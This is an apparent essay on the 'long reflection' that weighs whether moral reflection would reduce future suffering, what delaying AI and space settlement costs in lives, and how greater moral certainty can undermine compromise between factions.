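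The chance of expansion rises by ten percentage points in every row, but the result depends on the proportional rise. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent doubles the expected number of futures with expansion, so suffering in each would have to fall by more than half for reflection to reduce expected suffering. A rise from 90 to 100 per cent requires a fall of just over 10 per cent. Someone who thinks that humanity will probably survive and settle space therefore has less reason to worry about the survival effect. If she puts the chance at 50 per cent, reflection can at most double it, so any change in values that more than halves the suffering in each future is good on her view.

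The formula may be wrong to treat the futures that reflection saves as no better or worse than the others. *Which World Gets Saved* argues that the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on what sort of world would have suffered it. An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one, but a world war is more likely to destroy a violent one. So if violent people would make a terrible future, preventing nuclear war could be bad even though deflecting asteroids is good.

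Moral reflection could prevent war by making people less violent. But they might learn restraint only towards rivals who can hit back. Two nuclear powers could reason their way to a lasting peace and still farm chickens, which can suffer but can't retaliate.

### The case for optimism

Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their optimism on comparing what future people will want with what we would want after good reflection. Future people's preferences about others could match ours, be exactly opposed to them, or concern things we are indifferent to. Exact opposition seems unlikely, since there are vastly more ways for values to differ from ours than to be their reverse. A match is more likely if future people also care about moral reflection, because they will have more time, knowledge and intelligence for it than we do.

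Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think that deliberate effort produces far more good or bad experience than accident. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and only a small part of that goes to its most intense experiences. A mind designed purely for happiness could produce much more of it with the same energy. So even if most future people ignored the welfare of the minds that worked for them, a benevolent minority might create enough happiness to outweigh the harm. This argument works only on views that value creating happy minds, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that expansion into an empty universe would be bad on a strongly suffering-focused view.

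To people with such views, they suggest that the universe may already contain suffering that humanity could relieve. Using what they call wild guesses, they put the chance that the universe is already full of beings we would care about at 20 per cent. They assume that future altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on relieving suffering, so the expected share is 5 per cent of altruistic spending. They also assume that altruists would spend 40 times as much as people who want to cause suffering, whose spending would therefore equal 2.5 per cent of the altruists'. If both groups were equally efficient, humanity would, in expectation, relieve twice as much suffering as it creates.

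The result depends heavily on the ratio of 40 to 1. At a ratio of k to 1, humanity relieves 0.05k times as much suffering as it creates, so it does more harm than good if k is below 20. At 10 to 1, it creates twice as much suffering as it relieves.

A suffering reducer has good reason to question whether all altruists would share her goal. Someone who plants forests on a barren planet out of love for nature means well but also brings parasites and starving fledglings. Any civilization that lasts long enough to settle space probably strongly wants life to continue, and much of its altruism may go toward creating more life.

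The calculation also leaves out new suffering that nobody intends. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge elsewhere that some of the most discussed risks of vast suffering are side effects, such as suffering caused by indifference to minds that people use as tools. Including those risks would make the result worse by an unknown amount. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a later response to their essay, also focuses on key uncertainties of this kind.

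Even a small chance of spreading wildlife to other planets could outweigh the benefit of ending wild-animal suffering on Earth. Suppose a surviving humanity would certainly end all wild-animal suffering on Earth, but had a one-in-a-million chance of spreading wildlife to two million similar planets. The expected suffering added would be twice the suffering removed. This calculation relies on a tiny chance of an enormous harm, so someone who rejects fanaticism may reject it too.

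### What would happen without humanity

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point out that human extinction might not leave the universe empty. Aliens, or another species that evolved on Earth, might settle space instead and care less about suffering than people do. If the chance of this is 20 per cent, human expansion is the lesser evil only when expansion by the others would cause more than five times as much suffering. That condition is hard to meet, particularly because successors that took millions of years to evolve would reach less of the universe.

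Extinction caused by a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) is different, because the AI would probably soon settle space itself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore think preventing it is probably good even on the view most sceptical of the value of human survival. Their conclusion depends on the AI causing more suffering than people would, which is far from certain. An AI might create billions of suffering minds to do its work, but it would have no reason to fill planets with wildlife, whereas people might.

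Many disasters that could kill everyone are much more likely to kill only some people. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, argues that reducing extinction risk could therefore be good even if the future would be worse than extinction, because a catastrophe that humanity survived would probably make the future even worse. The survivors of a nuclear war might become crueller to outsiders and rush to build powerful AI. In that case, reflection that prevented such a war would leave civilization kinder as well as more likely to survive.

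People could also survive, reflect and decide not to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use made-up numbers to show why this option is worth less than it seems. In their example, settling space is worth −10 on a suffering-focused view if the settlers have good values, and −100 if they are indifferent. People with good values would stay home if they came to accept the suffering-focused view, which would raise the value from −10 to 0, but indifferent people would go anyway. Survival therefore preserves the choice to stay home mainly for people who would have done the least harm, whereas reflection might give the indifferent people better values, an improvement of up to 100.

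### What suffering reducers recommend

Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, examines what people should work on if they mainly want to prevent bad outcomes, especially s-risks, which are scenarios with vast amounts of suffering or other disvalue. In passages that Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, he tentatively concludes that on these views most work against extinction is unpromising and some may be harmful, with the exception of AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their designers intend. Greater stability and better values might offset some of the risks of expansion, but he doubts they would offset enough.

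Other suffering reducers place more importance on survival. David Pearce, a philosopher who hopes to abolish suffering through biotechnology, notes that only people or their successors could end the cruelties of nature. He also thinks it ethically fruitless to contemplate destroying civilization. Few suffering reducers would disagree, since violence would discredit their cause and a failed attempt could leave a harsher world. Their doubts about survival concern where to spend additional money.

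Drawing on work by David Althaus and Gloor, the Center for Reducing Suffering compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery where some of the prizes are terrible. Reducing s-risks improves the average ticket, however many tickets one wants. The organisation suggests that people who disagree about the ideal future could still agree to stay well away from the worst ones. For the same reason, reflection that led people to take s-risks seriously would be good on most moral views.

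People who weigh happiness and suffering equally can also doubt that survival is good if they are cautious enough. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* considers decision rules that give worse outcomes extra weight. For someone who cares impartially about the distant future, such a rule may sometimes recommend bringing extinction forward. According to the paper, many readers will likely find this conclusion absurd. They could reasonably blame either the rule or the underlying view of value.

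### Whether reflection leads people to care about suffering

Most people already disapprove of more cruelty than they prevent. In *Making Our Concern for Non-Human Beings Common Knowledge*, Vinding proposes documenting and publicising the concern for animals that people express in surveys. Politicians would learn that voters care, and people who had kept quiet because they thought their views were unusual might speak up. Reflection could have a similar effect by confronting people with what they already believe. A man who would report his neighbour for beating a dog may find it hard to explain why he pays for worse treatment of pigs. Students in the classroom experiments on meat bought less of it after studying the arguments.

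The record of actual conduct is much worse. By Brauner and Grosse-Holz's 2018 figures, there were three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish alive for every person. Meat consumption per person had been growing for more than 50 years. Someone in 1921 who saw concern for animals spreading and predicted that people would soon cause them less suffering would have been badly wrong. Vinding's *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes* gives historical reasons to doubt that humanity is steadily becoming wiser and more compassionate.

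However, factory farming grew because people could afford more meat and farmers learned to produce it cheaply, and hardly any society debated it first. Its growth therefore doesn't show that reflection fails to help animals, though it does show that suffering can increase enormously during a century of growing knowledge and concern.

Digital minds could repeat this pattern on a larger scale. They may have no faces, cries or bodies to arouse sympathy, and their owners might profit from ignoring them. But nobody has yet built an industry that depends on their suffering, and designers might be able to make them content at little cost. A little concern before such an industry exists could do more good than much more concern afterwards.

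Competition might also weaken concern for suffering. If two groups of settlers use conscious machines and only one pauses to check that the machines aren't in pain, the other will expand faster. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite a reply from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, who expects competition to favour patience rather than selfishness. Patient altruists could gather resources first and do good later, but someone who objects to making machines suffer can't wait until the settlement is complete to act on that objection. Tomasik adds that humane values have "only a mild degree of control in the present", and he would be surprised if they had much more later.

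Reflective people also often support expansion into space. Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, observes that transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, take the risk of future suffering somewhat seriously but typically want to spread sentient life across space. According to a Sentience Institute essay, prioritizing the prevention of extinction assumes that survival and space settlement have a highly positive expected value. The essay presents many arguments for and against this assumption.

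Members of the effective altruism movement have thought about these questions more than most people, and they still disagree. In the *Discussion Thread* for the EA Forum's 2025 debate week on existential choices, one participant thought a surviving civilization would have positive value, "but not robustly so". Another urged the movement to focus on preventing a future full of suffering, because most people already have a strong drive to perpetuate humanity. A third thought that most of the future's value probably lay in flourishing digital minds. These are only individual comments, but they suggest that people can reflect a great deal, care about suffering and still want a very large future.

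Reflection therefore seems more likely to make people care about suffering than to make them give it priority over everything else. This may be enough for a suffering reducer, because the kindness effect requires only that expansion involve much less suffering. For example, a utilitarian who designs happy digital workers reduces suffering without sharing the suffering reducer's view.

### Persuasion or open reflection

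Suffering reducers could instead try to spread their own values, which is called moral advocacy. Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, thinks this could be very effective because a minority can achieve a lot. Societies with little concern for animals still pass laws that require stunning before slaughter, and these and other basic welfare rules prevent much of the suffering that would otherwise occur. Advocacy also doesn't require detailed predictions, since people with better values can respond to whatever happens. Anthis (2018) argued for prioritizing the expansion of moral concern over AI alignment.

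Advocates can promote either basic values or particular causes. Vinding (2017) suspects that values are generally easier to spread. Most people will readily agree that extreme suffering matters, but few will become vegan when asked. But people may agree readily because agreeing requires nothing of them, and someone who accepts the value may never act on it.

In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) argues that changing society's long-term values wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it were possible. People with different values can compete for larger shares of the world's resources or work to increase the total, and they would all be better off if everyone did the latter. If a campaigner spends £1,000 persuading people to oppose space settlement and her opponent spends £1,000 persuading them to support it, opinion may end up where it started, when they could have spent the £2,000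 on something they both wanted.

Baumann replies that altruistic values are rarely exact opposites. If a selfish person starts to care about animals, few people lose by it. Advocacy also contributes to reflection by giving people arguments, and he thinks only the mere promotion of a view might be uncooperative. He adds that people in politics usually promote their own values first and negotiate afterwards, and that this works tolerably well.

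His reply works well for campaigns on behalf of animals or digital minds, but less well for a campaign against settling space, where the suffering reducer's gain would be a loss to a utilitarian who hopes for trillions of happy lives. Advocates also can't be sure their campaigns will have a lasting effect. Baumann concedes that campaigns may provoke opposition and that values may drift back, although he hopes converts will do useful work in the meantime.

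Christiano has more reason than many suffering reducers to trust open reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that he expects civilizations that keep reflecting to reach very good values, is willing to discard his own idiosyncratic judgements, and cares directly about what others would value after reflection. Someone who cares only about suffering may reject all three, especially if she is an anti-realist.

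Someone focused on reducing suffering might also suspect that reflection is biased against her view. Evolution favours creatures that want to go on living, and a culture that discouraged having children would tend to die out, so people may overrate the case for creating more life. But she may be biased too, since people can easily imagine one person's agony but not the happiness of a trillion people. Open discussion could expose either bias, while a campaign for one side would probably reinforce the bias that favours it.

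Even someone who is certain that she wants to reduce suffering needs help working out how to do it. Baumann notes that many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, which may increase suffering if most wild animals have bad lives. Vinding argues in *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world* that people should make a serious effort to compare the alternatives before settling on a cause or a way to pursue it. If a campaign is misguided, winning more supporters can make it more harmful.

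Most suffering reducers, then, have reason to support open reflection and argue for their view within it. They can also choose which questions to raise first. A public inquiry into how to prevent nuclear war would greatly affect humanity's chances of survival but might do little for animals. An inquiry into whether software can suffer, held before companies depend on the answer, would probably affect those chances little, but it could make a surviving civilization much kinder.

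## What it costs to wait

If a society wants to find out whether software can suffer before companies depend on the answer, the companies may have to wait. The case for reflection assumes that little is lost by waiting, but whether that is true depends partly on what has to wait.

### Delaying a decision or delaying technology

A country can cure malaria and double its income without permanently settling any of its values. If most progress carries on during the Long Reflection, as Ord expects, a patient who needs a new drug will still get it, so delaying value lock-in would not harm her.

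Delaying lock-in does require delaying a technology if using it is the irreversible step. For example, nobody could recall self-copying probes that had already left for other galaxies. It may also require delay if the technology would let its first owner impose a permanent order on everyone else. Advanced AI is the hardest case, because the same system might be able to both cure ageing and enforce a constitution forever. People could agree to use it only for medicine, but they would have to trust whoever controlled it.

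A very long wait also conflicts with growth. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year would be about 20,000 times larger after 500 years and about 10⁸⁶ times larger after 10,000 years, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Growth at that rate must therefore stop long before then, and it would probably stop sooner for a civilization that had agreed not to settle the stars.

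### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost while the stars remain unsettled. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars, and that each could support 10¹⁰ people. If each person lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10²³ lives, or about 3 × 10¹³ lives a second. Computers might support far more simulated people. Bostrom assumed 10⁴² operations a second for each star and 10¹⁷ for each mind, which makes the loss 10³⁸ lives a century. He gives this as about 10²⁹ lives a second, though 3 × 10²⁸ is closer, and the difference doesn't affect his argument.

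Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian should put safety first, even though these figures seem to favor hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses at most about a billionth of what they could support. Removing one percentage point of existential risk saves a hundredth of the total in expectation, so it is worth at least 10 million years of delay. Bostrom's paper was about what is lost through delay, but EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out that many writers now use his title for the loss of a future that never happens.

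By the same arithmetic, a total utilitarian should think that reflecting for 10,000 years loses no more value than adding a thousandth of a percentage point of existential risk. She should worry much more about an existential catastrophe during the wait. If the risk is one in a million each year, the chance of a catastrophe over 10,000 years is about 1 per cent. If it is one in 10,000 each year, the chance is 63 per cent. This danger counts against waiting only if acting sooner would have reduced it, as settling many planets might. On the total view, then, a long reflection loses little value if humanity is already extremely safe, or if hurrying wouldn't make it safer.

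### The price in lives

On a person-affecting view, the trillions of people who might be born later don't count. Bostrom reasoned in 2003 that if nobody now alive will live to see the stars settled, each existing person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Preventing extinction would then be very important, but not overwhelmingly more so than fighting poverty or disease. If some people now alive might live to enjoy the resources of an advanced civilization, they have far more to gain. Someone with this view must then balance the risk that people die of old age first against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone, so speed matters much more to her than to a total utilitarian, but it doesn't automatically come before safety.

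About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a new technology would prevent nearly all of these deaths, a year's delay means losing about that many lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, in expectation, 80 million of the eight billion people alive now. If only those people count, that reduction is worth a delay of about 1.3 years, compared with 10 million years on the total view.

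In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) analyses the trade-off in much more detail for AI that far exceeds human abilities. He considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work. He compares launching such a system to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, new medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x can be as high as 97 per cent. If medicine would add only 20 years, x must be below 33 per cent. These thresholds concern only average life expectancy, and a risk below them may still be unacceptable.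 Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once.

A second model asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate afterwards. The best waiting time is:

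t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay. The table shows some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
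| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is worthwhile only briefly if research is very fast, and not at all if research is useless. The best time to launch also depends on how people value later years. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, launching now is best in the model. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, it is best to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, launching now is best again.

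The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year so that people have an average of 40 years left. The actual rate is only about 0.8 per cent (62 million deaths a year among eight billion people), because most people are young enough to wait a while in little danger. At that rate, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is roughly ten years instead of eight months.

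In a later version, researchers make rapid progress on safety once they have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait. Someone who thinks life beyond about 70 adds little should want a much later launch, since the old have had their share and the young could lose theirs. Bostrom rejects this idea, but a believer who takes the Bible's "threescore years and ten" as the proper span of a life might accept it.

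Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept an even greater risk. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models don't imply any particular policy.

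All these deaths count against moral reflection only if it requires holding back life-saving technology. Better medicine could also reduce the number of people who die while waiting. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years, even without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch and still face a lower risk of dying than they would from a ten-year delay now. A society that wants a long debate should therefore prioritise medicine, although rulers who don't age might make lock-in more likely.

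People who give animals moral weight also have farming to consider. Farmers kill over a thousand land animals for every human death, so if a chicken's death matters a thousandth as much as a person's, this killing is worse than all human deaths together. Waiting prolongs it only if acting sooner would end it, and a permanent constitution written today would probably protect meat-eating. An animal advocate therefore has good reason to delay such a constitution while speeding up the development of cultured meat. She might even welcome slower economic growth, since people eat more meat as they get richer.

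### Values may change while people wait

Someone who expects to live forever and doesn't mind waiting may still want important decisions made soon, because later generations may have worse values. Argument may account for little of the change in a society's values over a century, since war, wealth, fashion and differences in how many children people have also change them.

Suppose a pacifist thinks that a permanent settlement made today would be worth 40 by her standards. She expects one made a century from now to be worth either 60 or 10, with equal probability, which is 35 on average, so she should prefer to settle now. She would do better to wait if she could watch values change and choose the best moment to stop. But later generations will decide when to stop by their own standards, and if they have come to admire conquest, they won't regret that the peaceful years have passed.

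There may also be brief periods when people can agree on something good. If countries had negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights ten years later, when the Cold War had hardened, they might have agreed on less. A liberal might think the present is such a period, because liberal societies may lose an advantage once machines do most of the work. But people tend to approve of the values they grew up with, so a bishop in 1250 would have had a similar reason to settle moral questions then.

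Even slow changes in values add up over a long period. Felix Stocker notes in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, an essay critical of the proposal, that 10,000 years is about 500 generations. If each generation keeps 99 per cent of what its parents valued, less than 1 per cent will remain after 500 generations. If each keeps 99.9 per cent, about 61 per cent will remain. This assumes that nobody recovers a lost value, which is too pessimistic. A moral realist may also regard much of the loss as the correction of mistakes. But it may still be a loss for someone who loves her present way of life for its own sake, even if every change followed from a good argument.

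People who fear where moral reflection will lead can seldom settle the future on their own terms instead. A Quaker who dreads what his descendants will believe gains nothing if a general makes his own values permanent next year. He should compare the people who would control an early decision with those who would control a later one. He might also try to secure a few protections now and leave the rest open, as Ord's comparison with constitutions suggests. This works better for a ban on torture than for kindness between neighbours, which is hard to write into law.

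### Who would enforce the wait

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would need a world government much more intrusive than preventing nuclear war or pandemics would require. He argues that many small choices about work, family and technology are correlated, and that within a few decades they add up to changes that are too hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would mean controlling ordinary life everywhere. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, which would be the kind of lock-in that the delay was meant to prevent.

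This is a serious problem for any plan to stop all irreversible change, but delaying value lock-in requires much less. Nobody can easily undo the spread of English or rebuild every city that grew up around the car, yet neither gives one set of values permanent control. Ord proposes only the few binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Rivals sometimes keep such rules. Under the Antarctic Treaty, in force since 1961, countries have set aside their territorial claims without a world government. But they had little to gain by breaking it, and settling the galaxy first might be worth far more.

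In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker argues that the proposal gets the order of events wrong. Removing the danger of nuclear war might require a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to create one is the kind of question the reflection should answer. MacAskill hoped that people with enhanced intelligence might take part, but whether people should alter themselves is another such question. Longer lives would let more participants see the end of the inquiry, but extending life that far would also be a momentous decision.

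His objection is strongest against an almost perfectly safe world that lasts for thousands of years. A treaty that cuts warhead numbers makes a nuclear war less destructive, and later governments can leave the treaty. So people may be able to reach moderate safety by reversible steps, though the earlier figures show that moderate safety isn't enough for a wait of 10,000 years.

Stocker also expects somebody to break off the reflection early. If the first group to explore the galaxy gains an advantage, each group has a reason to leave before the others, and a stronger one if it expects them to leave. He concludes that if everyone knew this, they would think the reflection had no chance of being completed. That conclusion depends on how much a group gains by leaving while the others wait. Suppose two groups would each get 10 from a completed reflection. If one leaves while the other waits,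 it gets 6 and the other gets nothing. If both leave, each gets 3. Each should then wait as long as it thinks the other is at least 43 per cent likely to wait. But if leaving while the other waits is worth 12, each should leave whatever it expects the other to do. Groups with linear views are the most likely to be in the second case, since they always want more galaxies.

There is also a moral objection that most of the people who live through a long reflection would never benefit from its result. Stocker quotes the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who rejected the idea that living people should be pillars holding up a floor for others to dance on. The objection is much weaker if ordinary progress continues and people enjoy the discussion, but Stocker observes that people who enjoy it enough may never want to stop.

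Stagnation could do other harm besides leaving people poorer than they might have been. Bostrom warns that a pause in AI development might cause a recession, and that people who expect no growth may start to fight over what already exists. If prosperity makes people more tolerant, as Cofnas argues, stopping growth could worsen the values that the delay was supposed to improve. It could also prolong the period in which humanity is in danger of destroying itself. Bostrom cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner suggesting that humanity can already build weapons that could destroy it but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, so faster growth might improve its long-run chances of survival.

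A pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it. In Bostrom's example, each generation of leaders is too young and healthy to be in a hurry, so it postpones the launch. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but might not if one dominant power or international body controlled the timing.

Short delays avoid much of this. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but current leads are only a few months long. A government moratorium could last longer, but with a greater risk of bureaucracy or military control. A worldwide ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development couldn't continue anywhere. He suggests that rivals could instead stop large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors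 to check compliance.

A fixed period also addresses part of Hanson's objection. If a delay ends unless people vote to renew it, a small group can't prolong it with a veto. But if renewal required unanimity, a small group could end a delay that nearly everyone still wanted. A majority vote every 20 years would avoid both problems, provided the losers accepted the result.

### Whether AI shortens the wait

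A few months might be long enough to test a machine, but that seems very short for working out what is valuable. AI could change that if it did most of the thinking. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* estimates that all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second, so it could repeat all that thinking in a millionth of a second. Stocker still has doubts, partly because people might make irreversible mistakes while building the computer. He also suspects that good philosophy depends on the circumstances in which people write it, so more computing may not help.

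In *How long is the long reflection?*, a November 2026 essay in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Stefan Torges separates learning, which gives people more accurate beliefs, from what he calls becoming, which changes what they value and how they decide. AI could greatly speed up learning. People would take longer to understand AI's discoveries, but they could defer to it once it had a good record, as patients defer to doctors.

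Becoming is different, because a person can learn what reflection would lead them to value without coming to value it. Suppose an AI simulates a vengeful man's future and reports that he would forgive his brother if he became wiser. He may believe the report and still want revenge. Torges thinks only experience, practice and engagement with other people could change what he wants, and that these take about as long as they do in an ordinary life.

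Having the AI predict what he will actually decide wouldn't help much either. If the prediction stays true after he hears it, either he would have made the same choice anyway, so it hasn't helped him decide, or hearing it caused his choice, so the AI has partly decided for him. If he would defy any prediction he heard, the AI can't give him a true one.

Torges thinks reflection could take only months if people handed almost all of it to AI. This may be sensible for factual questions, but for values it would give control of the future to the people they might have become after thousands of years of thought, whose aims could seem "extremely alien". People would have to live in the resulting world with the values they have now.

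Torges's distinction matters less to a moral realist who thinks that anyone who grasps the moral truth will be overwhelmingly moved by it. He accepts that learning might be enough in that case. Some values may also change faster than he suggests, as may have happened in the class on eating meat. But the Dallas participants moved back towards their old opinions, which fits his view that lasting change takes practice.

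At the present death rate, about three billion people would die if moral reflection took 50 years. If AI helped medicine prevent most of these deaths while the larger questions stayed open, many of the people who began the reflection could live to finish it.

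## How greater moral certainty can undermine compromise

Even if reflection took no time, it could do harm by making people less willing to compromise. The case for reflection depends on the assumption that it doesn't spoil bargains between people with different moral views, but some bargains require ignorance. If people learn too much before they agree, everyone's prospects can be worse than if nobody had learned anything.

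### A trade that needs no doubt

Moral trade is an exchange between people with different moral views that each thinks makes the world better. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants fewer animals to suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, but he eats meat and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that he will give up meat if she gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for something they value more.

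Paul can be certain that animals don't matter and still accept Victoria's offer, because several hundred dollars a year for the poor is worth more to him than the convenience of meat. Ord points out that each must trust that the other will keep the promise and wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Reflection can make the second condition harder to believe. If Paul is about to spend a year studying the ethics of meat, he may give it up on his own, and Victoria would be paying for something she could have had for nothing. But she can wait and make the same offer in a year if he remains unconvinced.

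### Doubt about what is right and doubt about who will rule

Other compromises do depend on doubt. Suppose a duchess owns an island. She is 60 per cent confident that farmers should have it and 40 per cent confident that it is sacred and should go to pilgrims. On each view, giving the favoured group a share x of the island is worth √x, so the first acres that group receives add the most value. If she weighs each view by her confidence in it, she does best to give the farmers 69 per cent and the pilgrims 31 per cent. If an inquiry makes her 90 per cent confident in the farmers' case, she will leave the pilgrims about 1 per cent.

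The inquiry is good by the duchess's own standards, as Good's theorem predicts, because she is one person making one choice. It is a gamble for the farmers and the pilgrims, because one group will get the whole island if she becomes certain. If both groups accept her odds of 60 to 40, the inquiry lowers the farmers' expected value from 0.83 to 0.60 and the pilgrims' from 0.55 to 0.40. The pilgrims may reject those odds, since they are sure that the island is sacred. They should welcome the inquiry if they think it is more than about 55 per cent likely to come out in their favour.

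People also compromise because they don't know who will be in charge, even when each side is certain it is right. Reflection can remove this doubt too. If people vote according to their moral opinions, a long public debate will show which view is gaining followers, and an AI system that could predict the result would show this sooner.

### Paying a forecaster to keep quiet

Public knowledge can undermine insurance in the same way. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) showed that a community of cautious people might pay an outsider not to reveal the future until they had traded.

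An example with two farmers illustrates why, using some figures from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). One farmer harvests 100 sacks in a wet year and 25 in a dry year, and the other does the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and each farmer values a harvest at the square root of the number of sacks. Without sharing, each has an expected value of 7.5. If they agree to share equally, each gets 62.5 sacks whatever the weather, which is worth 7.91.

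If a perfect forecast arrives before they agree, the farmer who is about to have a good year will refuse to share. The total harvest is the same, but each farmer's prospects, judged before the forecast, fall back to 7.5, the value of 56.25 sacks for certain. Each would therefore have given as much as 6.25 sacks to prevent the forecast. Even without such information, people share too little risk because they ignore some of the benefits to others, according to *The Two Faces of Information*.

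Hirshleifer identified two exceptions. Early information can be worth having if people use it to produce more. If the forecast let each farmer choose better seed and harvest ten extra sacks, their prospects without any sharing would be about 8.2, so they should want the forecast. Information also does no such harm if it arrives after people have made their trades.

He also distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Tomorrow's weather will become obvious to everyone, so a forecast only reveals it sooner, but the properties of a new alloy stay hidden unless somebody investigates. The winner of a power struggle will also become obvious in time, whereas a moral truth, if there is one, may stay hidden unless people look for it. Reflection that only revealed the winner early would spoil a compromise, as the forecast spoiled the farmers' agreement. If reflection also corrected people's mistakes,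 that benefit might make up for the lost compromise, as the better seed did for the farmers.

### Two factions

Suppose two factions each have a 50% chance of gaining all of a country's resources, and each values a share x at √x. If the winner takes everything, each faction's expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. An equal split gives each √0.5, or about 0.71, for certain, so both should sign an agreement to split. But if they wait until they know who has won, the winner will refuse, because keeping everything is worth 1 to it and splitting is worth only 0.71.

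Partial knowledge also undermines compromise, though less than full knowledge does. Suppose a faction values a share s at √s. If it has a probability p of winning everything and otherwise gets nothing, it values the contest at p, so it will accept any guaranteed share above p².

| Stronger faction's chance of winning | Least it will accept | Least the weaker faction will accept | Left to bargain over |
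|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

If the odds are even and a poll is about to move them to 70 to 30 in either direction, the amount left to bargain over will fall from 50 to 42 per cent. A faction will no longer accept an equal split once its chance exceeds about 71 per cent.

The table assumes that the factions agree about the odds of winning. But people with strong moral convictions may be too confident that they will win. If each faction is, learning the real odds can help them compromise, as it could for Fearon's two countries.

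### Linear views and small differences

If both factions hold linear views, each values a share x of the resources at x. An even chance of winning everything is then worth 0.5, the same as an equal split, so neither faction has a reason to split the resources as insurance against losing. They might still agree to split them to avoid a fight. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the resources, each faction could expect only 0.4 from fighting.

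Great wealth can push people towards linear aims even if they don't reflect on their values, which is a reason to bargain early. Forethought notes that if people bargained now, many could get most of what they want, because they would ask for things they only need a limited amount of. For example, two clans that each need winter pasture may be able to share a valley. But if their descendants are so rich that they want only more and more galaxies, one clan can get more only if the other gets less.

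Some groups can still share resources after they become rich and certain of their moral views. If one group wants people to be blissful and another wants them to be wise, a society of blissful, wise people might nearly satisfy both groups. Forethought calls this a hybrid good. Groups can also divide resources according to what each cares about. Those who want a pleasant, familiar kind of life might take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the total utilitarians.

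People whose moral views look similar may have less to trade, which Forethought calls a "narcissism of small differences". In one of its examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie could build temples that spare Claudia's forests, but she has nothing comparable to offer Bob, because they think nobody can worship both gods at once.

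More exact values made a bargain easier for London and Mohseni's arborist and baker, but they can also make one harder. If two people who vaguely want a happy society each arrive at a linear view with a different exact recipe for happiness, a mix of the two recipes will probably be poor by both standards.

### Threats

People who can bargain can also make threats. A threat here is a commitment to make the world worse by another person's standards unless that person gives something up. Even if the victim gives in and the threatened harm never happens, she may reasonably think the world would have been better if the two had never been able to deal with each other.

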